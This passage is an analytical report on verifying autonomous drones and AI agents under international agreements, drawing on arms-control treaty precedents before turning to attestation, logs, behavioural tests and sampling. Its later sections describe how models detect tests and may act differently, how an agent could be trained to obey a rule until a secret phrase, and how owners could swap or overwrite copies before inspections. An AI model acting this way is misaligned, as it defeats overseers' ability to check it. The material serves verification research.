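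In mid-2025 Shijian-21 and another Chinese satellite came so close together that ground telescopes could not see them as separate objects. American inspector satellites were nearby. Outside analysts inferred that the two Chinese satellites had docked to practise refuelling, but could not see whether any fuel had passed between the satellites.

### What an observer can learn about an autonomous system

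Outside observers can best check an autonomous system's position, emissions, network traffic and effects. A drone that goes back and forth in parallel lines is probably surveying. Its sonar may show whether it is mapping the seabed or listening for submarines, and frequent radio signals suggest an operator is in contact. Radio silence is harder to interpret, because the drone might be working autonomously, saving power or broken.

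Defenders can log when an AI agent connects, how much data it moves, and which files it opens or changes on their computers. Long pauses before each step might suggest that the agent is waiting for a model on a distant server or for a person's approval. Encryption hides the content of the agent's messages, and relays can hide where the messages go. The agent's effects are the most reliable evidence, but it may already have done the harm by the time defenders see them.

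The system's objectives are much harder to observe. A drone that spends a week outside a harbour might be measuring currents or waiting for a submarine to leave, and its track could be the same in both cases. Instructions have no physical signature comparable to the gamma rays that uranium gives off. The owner can also send new instructions after the observers leave, so even a complete record of what a drone has done covers only the tasks it has had so far.

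Watching a drone for longer shows only how it behaves in situations that arise. A navy could cross a drone's path to see how it avoids a collision, though doing so repeatedly would start to look like interference. It could not safely stage a war or a hijacking. A navy might watch a foreign drone steer around ships for a year and still not know what it would do after losing contact with its operator.

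## Treaties that open state systems to foreign inspectors

A state that wants to learn more about another state's equipment than it can observe from outside normally needs permission to examine it. Since 1959, governments have given that permission in advance by treaty, in one case for nuclear missiles. These treaties are compatible with immunity because a state may waive its own protection. Under them, the equipment's owner consents to inspection, whereas in *The Schooner Exchange* Marshall inferred that a host had consented to leave a visiting warship alone.

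### Ships and stations in Antarctica

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there but lets armed forces support scientific work. Under Article VII, the original members and other states that do substantial research in Antarctica may each appoint their own nationals as observers. Observers can go anywhere on the continent at any time. They may enter any station, examine its equipment, and board ships and aircraft at points where cargo or people are loaded or unloaded. The article sets no period of notice and does not list anything that the host may cover up.

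Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty makes no exception for warships, although several countries supply their stations with naval vessels. A navy's icebreaker that is unloading fuel at a station is therefore open to inspection by foreign observers. It regains its full immunity when it returns to sea, because the treaty does not affect states' rights on the high seas. This rule is probably the closest precedent for inspecting a state-operated craft. Access depends on where the craft is and what it is doing, and the observers do not have to suspect a violation.

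An aerial drone kept at a station is plainly part of the station's equipment. A glider that a ship releases offshore is probably not covered, because releasing it to collect data is not unloading cargo in the ordinary sense. Observers would have to examine the glider while it was at the station or aboard a ship in the unloading area.

States have regularly used Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty. Australian teams have carried out inspections on 12 occasions since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*, and American observers visited Soviet stations as early as 1964. A 1991 protocol extended inspections to environmental protection, and observers' optional checklists now include one for waste disposal sites. The system has also survived hostility between members. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty after they went to war in 1982 over islands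 north of the treaty area.

Antarctica's inspection system has not been tested by a member that was hiding something of great military value. The ban on military activity came first, and few governments had wanted to base forces there anyway, so they gave up little by opening their stations.

### Visits on the Moon

Article XII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other member states. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult, keep everyone safe and avoid disrupting work at the site. The right exists "on a basis of reciprocity", which most naturally means that a state refusing visitors can expect to be refused in return.

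Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens "space vehicles" on the Moon to representatives of other parties, on a basis of reciprocity. It doesn't mention a crew, so it also applies to robotic landers and rovers, which are most of what states have put on the Moon since 1972. No state has used this right. The closest event to such a visit was in November 1969, when the crew of Apollo 12 walked to the uncrewed lander Surveyor 3 and brought back its camera, but they didn't need another country's permission because the lander was American.

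The text also does not specify how much a visitor may see. The right to visit a rover does not clearly include the right to open its casing or read its memory. Advance notice also matters more for a computer than for a building, because an owner with a day's warning can delete a program but cannot easily remove a laboratory.

### The Seabed Treaty and objects without an owner

The 1971 Seabed Treaty forbids its members to place nuclear weapons, or installations for storing or launching them, on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The Soviet Union first proposed opening every seabed installation to other members on a reciprocal basis, the same rule as for the Moon. The United States considered this impractical because coastal states already had rights on the seabed. Article III, the compromise, provides for verification in stages.

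Any member may observe what others do on the seabed, provided that it does not interfere. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must consult the state responsible. If the doubts persist, it notifies the other members, and the states concerned cooperate on further checks "as may be agreed", which can include inspecting the object. Other members in the region may take part. If this does not settle the doubts, the member may refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

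Article III also covers an object whose owner is unknown. The state that finds it must first ask the members in the region, and any others that might know, who owns it. If one of them is found to be responsible, the ordinary stages apply. If nobody can identify the owner, the finder may inspect the object but must invite the states in the region to take part.

This is a sensible way to handle unmarked drones. The treaty would not have applied to the American glider in 2016, which was neither fixed to the seabed nor suspected of carrying a nuclear weapon. But a similar rule for drones would have required China to ask before examining what it called an "unidentified device", and the *Bowditch* was close enough to answer at once. Inviting neighbours also helps, because witnesses make it harder for the finder to copy data under the pretext of checking for explosives.

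The treaty's review conferences noted that no member had needed to go beyond observation. That is little evidence of whether the later stages would work. Members hardly wanted the fixed launchers they gave up, since submarines are a better place for nuclear missiles than the ocean floor. An owner could also stop an inspection by not agreeing to it.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further. It bans the making, possession and use of chemical weapons, and its members run an organisation in The Hague whose inspectors routinely visit the sites that members declare. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a place it suspects, anywhere on another member's territory or under that member's jurisdiction or control. This arguably includes a warship or a base in a third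 country, and the procedures provide for a "host state" in the latter case.

The accusing state sends its request to the organisation's director-general and Executive Council. The request must name the state to be inspected, describe the suspected violation and include the information behind the suspicion. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This requires a three-quarter majority of all council members, which is 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it.

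The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable, which starts when the inspectors reach the agreed point of entry, usually an airport. The table gives the deadlines for a site that the state has not declared.

| Hours after arrival | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
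| 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes an alternative that encloses it |
| 36 | It has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | It gives the team access inside |
| 192 | The team finishes, if it uses the full 84 hours allowed for the inspection |

Between hours 36 and 108, the two sides have up to 72 hours to negotiate the perimeter at the site. If they cannot agree, the inspected state's version becomes final. Meanwhile, the team can watch the exits, search departing vehicles within limits, and take air, soil and wipe samples from a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. A state that wanted to remove a production line would have to get it past the inspectors or move it before they arrived.

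The inspection team may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. This gap is tolerable when the concern is tanks of nerve agent, but an employee could carry an AI system's memory out in a pocket.

### Managed access

Once inside, the team negotiates with the host over what it will see. Under what the convention calls managed access, the host may hide sensitive items but must still answer the inspectors' question. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off its computers and turn off instruments that display data. It may limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances or their breakdown products are present, so that a sample does not reveal an unrelated industrial secret. If a site has many similar buildings, the inspectors may have to choose some at random. In exceptional cases, the host may allow only one inspector into a room.

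If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might, for instance, lift part of a cover or let the team look into a room from the doorway. The host may withhold things to protect its national security, but not to conceal a breach of the convention.

Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. The team cannot include citizens of the accusing or accused state. The accuser may propose an observer, whom the host should normally accept, and inspectors record any refusal in their report. The host sees a draft within 20 days and can ask the organisation to keep unrelated secrets out of the final version. The final version must also assess how far the host cooperated, so a host that covers everything will receive an unfavourable report.

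### Why no state seems to have used the procedure

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and no challenge inspection is publicly known to have taken place. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described such a request as a venture into "uncharted territory". The paper was prompted by an attack in April 2018 on Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town, in which a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people. In other cases, the United States has accused several members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the convention at its base at Guantanamo Bay.

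This is partly because states have gentler options. A member can ask another to explain itself, and the other must reply within 10 days. After Douma, the organisation sent a fact-finding mission under a separate arrangement with Syria.

The procedure also puts the accuser at some risk. Supplying evidence for a suspicion may reveal a spy or an intercepted conversation. The accused state may have more than four days after the team lands to clean up the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will say the inspection cleared it. The Executive Council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the costs. A government that sends inspectors to a rival's military laboratory can also expect a similar request in return.

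These reasons are inferences, since governments rarely explain why they did not do something. The right may be useful even without any inspections, because a state might comply with the convention partly for fear of being inspected. But that fear probably fades the longer nobody requests an inspection. Each year without a request also makes the next one look more hostile, which is a good reason for any new inspection system to include routine visits.

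### Counting warheads under New START

The best evidence that rivals can inspect each other's most sensitive weapons comes from New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that entered into force in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers with deployed weapons. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites that held only non-deployed systems. The earlier START treaty had allowed 28 inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that one Type One inspection achieved as much as two under the earlier treaty.

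The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the central step in these inspections. At a missile or submarine base, the host declared how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles themselves. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This form of managed access was used regularly, and it worked because the inspectors only needed to check a number.

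Checking one missile per visit is a form of sampling. Suppose one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead and inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year. The chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Such inspections are therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but often miss small violations.

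The United States and Russia used almost every inspection that New START allowed. They had made 328 by 2021, all before April 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That is about 36 a year, the maximum for both countries together. They had also exchanged 21,727 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

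New START also covered the long-range missiles that Russia carries on trucks, which can leave their bases and hide. Each missile had a unique identifier and came under the treaty as soon as it left the factory. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its plant at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it, and had to report its arrival. The treaty did not let inspectors pursue the trucks. Similarly, inspectors could count the warheads on a submarine's missile at base, but had no right to find or board the submarine on patrol.

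The negotiators also avoided some inspections by banning the conversion of missile-defence silos into silos for long-range missiles. Without that ban, Russia could have demanded to look inside American interceptor silos to check that they held only interceptors.

### How the inspections ended

Both governments agreed to halt inspections in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, not because of espionage or cheating. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused. That August, Russia suspended inspections, blaming Western travel restrictions, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

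The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data, then most of its notifications. The U.S. State Department (2023) also announced that it would no longer facilitate Russian inspections on American territory.

The United States continued to monitor Russia's forces with satellites and other remote equipment, but these provided only partial information. In its report on 2024, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. The department conceded that inspections would not have removed all doubt either.

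New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never accepted the offer. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* reports that a week after the treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but neither side has any right to check whether the other is complying.

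On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). RT's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks.

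The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's sites soon. One of its researchers has proposed a substitute called "cooperative technical means", in which states would agree to use national or commercial satellites to check how many launchers and bombers each has. This might work for silos, but it would help much less with anything a satellite cannot see into.

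### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare because states fear secret cheating but also refuse the inspections that could prove their honesty. According to the paper, they refuse because inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns where its guards stand and how its defences work.

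Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model with two states. One may secretly build weapons, and the other may monitor it, attack it or build weapons of its own. The arming state chooses whether to be closed, so that its rival has only spies and satellites, or open to inspection. For a deal without inspections to hold, cheating must not pay. With one symbol added to shorten it, their condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

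The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is the arming state's gain from having the new weapons, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, k is the cost of that work, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs. S, on the left, is the total value the deal saves for both states, and so the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward. The cheater loses the reward if its work succeeds, because the new weapons become obvious, or if the work fails but the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ.

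As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, S 10, G 40 and k 1, and treat δ as 1. The temptation is worth 3. If spies and satellites detect failed work 10 percent of the time, the threatened loss is 1.9, which is less than the temptation, so the deal fails. If inspectors could raise detection to 30 percent, the threatened loss would be 3.7, and honesty would be the better choice.

But inspections also change what each side could expect from a war. On these numbers, the arming state needs about 8.1 of the 10 units to stay honest, which leaves 1.9 for its rival. If what the inspectors learn makes an attack worth more than 1.9 units to the rival, the rival will break the deal and attack. The arming state can foresee this, so it will refuse inspections. When every level of inspection is either too weak to deter cheating or too revealing to be safe, no deal is possible, even though both states would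 be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive United Nations inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the results to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was still hiding weapons. That fear had some basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. The obstruction convinced other governments that Iraq was hiding something and contributed to the 2003 war.

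Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to check that Germany remained weak. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without entering the other's territory, and they agreed to inspections in the rare cases where these revealed little beyond whether the other side was complying.

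The theory explains the design of New START well, since the covers on the re-entry vehicles kept inspectors from learning more than how many there were. Russia's broader quarrel with the United States over Ukraine seems to explain the treaty's collapse better than the theory does. When Putin announced the suspension, he did voice the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones and now wanted to inspect such places. But Russia had been blocking inspections for months before Ukrainian drones first hit those bases in December 2022. Even a well-designed inspection system may therefore fail if one side uses access as leverage in another dispute.

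### What would carry over to drones and software agents

| Treaty | What is open | Notice | What the owner may withhold | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft while loading or unloading | None required | Nothing listed | Regular since 1963 |
| Outer Space Treaty | Stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon | "Reasonable" | Unclear | None |
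| Seabed Treaty | Suspected weapons installations | Consultation first | Anything it does not agree to open | Observation only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any suspected place under a member's control | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | Sensitive items unrelated to chemical weapons | No known challenge inspection |
| New START | Bases and storage sites for long-range weapons | Short | The design of re-entry vehicles | 328 inspections, none after March 2020 |

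None of these treaties gives foreigners a right to open a military craft during a mission. States have inspected each other's equipment under only two of them, and they did so in port, at a base or at a station. The most realistic arrangement for drones would be similar. A navy might let inspectors examine a survey drone on the quay before it leaves or after it returns, when it is easy to find and the inspection would not interrupt its work. However, the owner could change the drone's software as soon as the inspectors had gone.

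Identifiers and notices of movement should also carry over to large craft. A state could give each uncrewed ship a permanent number and tell its neighbours before sending one into their exclusive economic zones. Russia's mobile missiles were easier to track than drones in one respect, because new missiles came from a known factory with an American satellite overhead. Drones come from many factories, including commercial ones, and a small one fits in a van. Software doesn't come out of a factory, and its owner can make a thousand copies of an agent without moving anything a satellite could see.

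The timetable for challenge inspections depends heavily on the site staying in place. A host may take 108 hours to give inspectors access, and in that time a drone moving at five knots would travel 540 nautical miles. An AI agent could finish its task and delete itself before the Executive Council had voted. Inspecting either would first require a way to preserve the evidence, such as an order to return the drone to port or a sealed copy of the agent and its logs.

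The council's voting rule is easier to adapt because it does not depend on what inspectors are looking for. If each inspection needed majority approval, powerful states would probably never be inspected. Letting inspections proceed unless three quarters of the council objects at least leaves the accused state and its allies to gather the votes to stop one.

Reciprocity is more doubtful. New START gave two sides with similar arsenals the same limits and the same number of inspections. A state that sends many drones towards a rival's coast would have to open far more of them than it could inspect in return, so it has less to gain from an equal rule. The United States sends survey ships and gliders into the South China Sea, while China does nothing comparable off California on a routine basis. The imbalance would shrink if China expanded its operations abroad.

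Managed access transfers best to autonomous systems when inspectors are checking physical features. An owner could cover most of a drone and still let inspectors confirm that it has no explosives, or no sonar for tracking submarines. Managed access is harder to apply when inspectors are checking how a system behaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover its computers and log them off, because computers are usually irrelevant to a search for nerve agent. An autonomous system's computer holds the instructions that inspectors want to know about, and perhaps also the owner's most valuable secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore look for ways to check models, data and code without revealing them.

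## How a deployed AI system could be inspected

Suppose two rival governments agree to keep their AI agents out of hospital computers and to let each other's inspectors check. The inspectors would want to know which model an agent runs on, what standing instructions it has, and what tools and permissions it can use, such as passwords or the ability to run code. They would also want a record of what it has done. They would have to make sure the copy they examined matched the copies in use, since a government could easily show them a harmless one.

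A deployed system's instructions and tools matter as much as its model. The same model can summarise medical research or break into a hospital's network, depending on what its operator asks it to do and which passwords the model has.

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks: checking that an owner's declared uses of AI chips are accurate, and checking that it has no undeclared uses. They designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, such as training a leading model. A few agents on a spying mission need far fewer chips. Inspectors could perhaps verify the agents a government declared, but they could hardly show that it had no others.

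| Means | What inspectors need | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Signed measurements from the chips, and the approved values | Which model, instructions and tools a machine has loaded |
| Tamper-evident logs | The agent's records, and hashes of them that a third party holds | What the agent did, if the records are complete |
| Re-running recorded work | Recorded inputs and outputs, and the model on a machine that both sides trust | Whether the declared model produced those outputs |
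| Behavioural tests | A working copy and test scenarios | How that copy acts in those scenarios |
| Interviews | Staff who can speak freely | What the system is for, and what the records leave out |
| Data centre visits | Entry to the building | How many chips there are and how they connect |

### Hardware attestation

Attestation can identify what a machine is running without revealing the model or its code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic method. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of the model and its code, then signs the hash with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors test a copy, record its hash, and later compare that hash with the one from a machine in service. If the two match and the signatures are genuine, the machine is running the model they tested.

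In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this was one to four years away. By November 2026, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) had described a service in which attestation covers the machine's system image, its permitted programs and their startup commands. The model starts only after the graphics chips pass a separate check. *Beyond Training* (2026) predicts that providers could meet a legal requirement for attestation within two or three years. But it reports that Google's and Amazon's main services for running models did not offer attestation to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such feature.

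The same method can cover an agent's instructions and tools. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions with approved versions, and blocks the agent from running if anything differs. This was only a simulation, and it did not measure the underlying machine. The check ran only once, when a request first arrived, so an owner could pass it and then change the tools. The approved standing instructions also do not reveal the mission, which may arrive later as an ordinary message.

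The most serious attack is to extract the chip's secret key, which would let the attacker sign false measurements on another machine. Cloud customers use attestation to protect themselves from the company that holds their data, but in an inspection it would have to protect inspectors from a government that owns the chips and has laboratories to open them. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its chips' secure mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. Inspectors may also distrust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector, for example, would have little reason to believe a signature just because it came from an American chip.

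Cryptography may eventually remove the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves, without exposing the model, that it produced a given response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which might be acceptable for a random sample of responses but not for everything an agent does in a day. The proof also would not cover a second model that the government runs elsewhere.

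### Logs and re-running

An agent's log should list the messages it received, the tools it used and the connections it made, which should show whether it entered a hospital's network. Most agents keep only a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). A hash chain makes later changes detectable because each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the owner gives the latest hash to a third party, the owner can't then rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

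But a hash chain cannot reveal events that the owner never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept flagged none of them, while a log outside that software flagged all 28. Proving compliance therefore takes independent records that would have shown any violation, although one authentic record of a forbidden act, together with a complete list of the agent's permissions, can prove a violation. A government that blames a hijacker for its agent's break-in cannot prove it with its own log alone.

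Devices on the data centre's cables could provide independent records. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that both sides have vetted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips even if the two sides cannot agree on a processor to trust. Both approaches would need more development, and an owner could avoid the recorder by running the agent somewhere else.

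Inspectors can also check the log against the model. They pick recorded exchanges at random, give the same inputs to the declared model on a trusted machine, and compare the answers. But the same model can answer the same input differently. *DiFR* (2025) recounts a test in which a large Chinese model received the same input 1,000 times, under settings that should always select the most likely next word, and gave 80 different answers. Tiny rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model selects. *DiFR* offers a way to distinguish these harmless differences from those caused by a changed model.

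Re-running a sample of recorded exchanges works well against systematic fraud. If a government swapped in another model for all its agents, almost any sample would show it. A single break-in among a million exchanges would probably not be in the sample, and if it were, re-running it would only confirm that the record was authentic. Inspectors would still have to read the record, which would expose the mission. They would also need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

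Inspectors without access to the model itself can try to identify it from its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match the original. Outside checks can catch careless or cost-cutting substitution, but a government that expected them would be harder to catch. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on outputs often hold up poorly against realistic substitution.

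### Behavioural tests

To test the hospital rule, inspectors could put an agent in a simulated ministry network with a route into a simulated hospital. AI companies already run tests of this kind. But the agent may behave differently on a real mission, because models can often detect when they are being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading closed models also scored well above 0.5.

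The effect of suspecting a test on a model's behaviour is less certain. *SayDo* (2026) studied models that control robots, which is closer to a drone's work than conversation is. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be the correct response, but then carried out the operator's instruction. Reading a model's reasoning also misses any suspicion that the model does not express.

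*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Training may make test results harder to interpret. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

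A government could also cheat by training an agent to obey the hospital rule until it receives a secret phrase. Inspectors who did not know the phrase could test the agent for a year without seeing a violation.

### Interviews and data centre visits

People can explain what a system is for, which inspectors cannot learn from a hash. Inspectors could question engineers separately about who approves missions and what the logs omit, then check their answers for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well established, but are unsure how effective they would be, because accomplices may lie well. They also recommend whistleblower programmes. The value of these programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

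Both would work less well in an intelligence service, where telling foreigners about an operation is normally a crime. They may also become less useful as AI agents replace staff. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an agent loyal only to its government would be less likely than a person to report a violation, and would have little reason to fear prison or a ruined career.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre visits as ready to use, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check the connections between machines, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. A stricter audit would add surprise visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, but experts cited in the paper do not consider this feasible yet.

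Electricity use gives some clues about what chips are doing, though Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise these clues. They suggest letting inspectors briefly read the code while measuring power and network activity during approved work. If later measurements differ from that pattern, the inspectors can ask to see the code again. Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI data centres on sensitive military sites, where monitoring is harder, but a military base is a natural place for a government to run its own agents.

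### How many copies to check

A government might run thousands of agents, and inspectors could examine only some of them closely. If a share *p* of the agents breaks a rule and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one violator is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 percent of agents break the rule, checking 20 gives a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Inspectors would have to check 59 to reach 95 percent.

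This assumes that inspectors recognise every bad copy they examine. If a test exposes a bad copy only with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. When *d* is one half, checking 59 copies gives about a 78 percent chance, and inspectors need to check 119 to reach 95 percent. When *d* is one tenth, checking 59 copies gives only about a 26 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes 598. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the tests are independent. If every bad copy can detect the test and pass it, checking 598 copies is little better than checking one.

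The calculation also assumes that the copies don't change. A missile crew needs hours and heavy equipment to change the warheads on a missile, but the owner of an AI system can overwrite every rule-breaking copy within seconds of learning that inspectors are coming, and restore the old version once they leave. If the owner does this, *p* is zero during the visit, and inspectors will find no rule-breaking copies however many they sample.

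Inspectors could make this harder by demanding hashes of all running copies at random times, before choosing which to examine. Software is easier to check than missiles in this respect, because identical copies have identical hashes. If inspectors could trust the attestation, they could verify the identity of every declared copy and run detailed tests on only one copy of each version. They would still miss any copy the government didn't declare, and two copies with the same hash could act differently if given different orders.

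### What a captured craft would reveal

A navy that seizes a drone gets a machine its owner has not prepared for inspection. The navy can see the sensors, radios and any explosives, but what it learns about the software depends largely on encryption. The owner could keep the decryption key ashore, but a drone that works without radio contact has to decrypt its own instructions, so it usually needs a key on board while it operates. A navy with a good laboratory may be able to extract that key.

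Designers can make inspection difficult. Scher and Thiergart describe enclosures that destroy an AI chip if they detect tampering, and a drone could carry something similar. Remote erasure is less dependable, because a submerged drone cannot receive an ordinary radio signal and a finder can block the signal by putting the drone in a shielded room. A cautious designer would have the drone erase its data automatically when someone opens the casing or when it loses contact for too long. Losing power also clears a computer's working memory, which may hold the only readable copy of the mission.

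Whoever captures a software agent has less to examine, because the model often stays on a distant server. Once the owner notices the capture, it can cut the program off from that server.

| Matter | Seizure | Cooperative inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and payload | Open to full examination | Visible except for what the owner covers |
| Instructions and logs | Readable only if the finder defeats the encryption before the data disappear | Readable as far as the owner agrees |
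| Match with other copies | Usually unknown | Possible to check through attestation |
| Time to prepare or hide evidence | Little | Depends on the notice |
| Secrets at risk | Design, performance, stored data and perhaps the model | Whatever the covers and limits fail to protect |

The model could be the owner's worst loss, because someone who finds the system and copies the model could use it or test it for weaknesses as often as they liked. A cooperative inspection can avoid this by keeping the model in protected hardware. Inspectors also need to keep their test scenarios secret, because an owner who learned them could train the next version to pass.

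Cooperation is clearly better for checking the hospital rule, because it can cover the whole declared fleet and requires revealing fewer secrets. Where the law permits it, seizure is better for checking whether a particular drone carries explosives. A government that expects captures will probably keep its best models off small drones, so inspecting a captured one may reveal little about what the government's other systems can do.

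### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could build the treaty's rules into the agent, as Maas and Olasunkanmi propose in *Treaty-Following AI*, instead of inspecting every mission. The agent would obey its operators except when an order would break those rules.

In a simple version, the agent would write out its legal reasoning before it accepted a goal or took a step. It would look for a possible conflict with the treaty, find the relevant provision and consider the plausible readings. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of a designated tribunal. It would then estimate how likely the act was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was above the level the treaty allowed. An agent that found a hospital's password while spying on a ministry would recognise that the treaty banned using it and look for another way.

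Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that such agents would need less intrusive human inspection, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. This is a real advantage, because if an agent would refuse an unlawful order, inspectors would not have to read its orders. They could confirm that it had the approved model and treaty text, and the government could keep the agent's missions secret.

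The main objection is that someone has to verify the refusal. A government could remove the treaty text, retrain the agent or give the job to another one. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that publishing an agent's instructions would create a new problem, because each side would have to verify that the other's agents used them and kept using them. They also note that if the treaty covers only some agents, a government could route forbidden work through another department.

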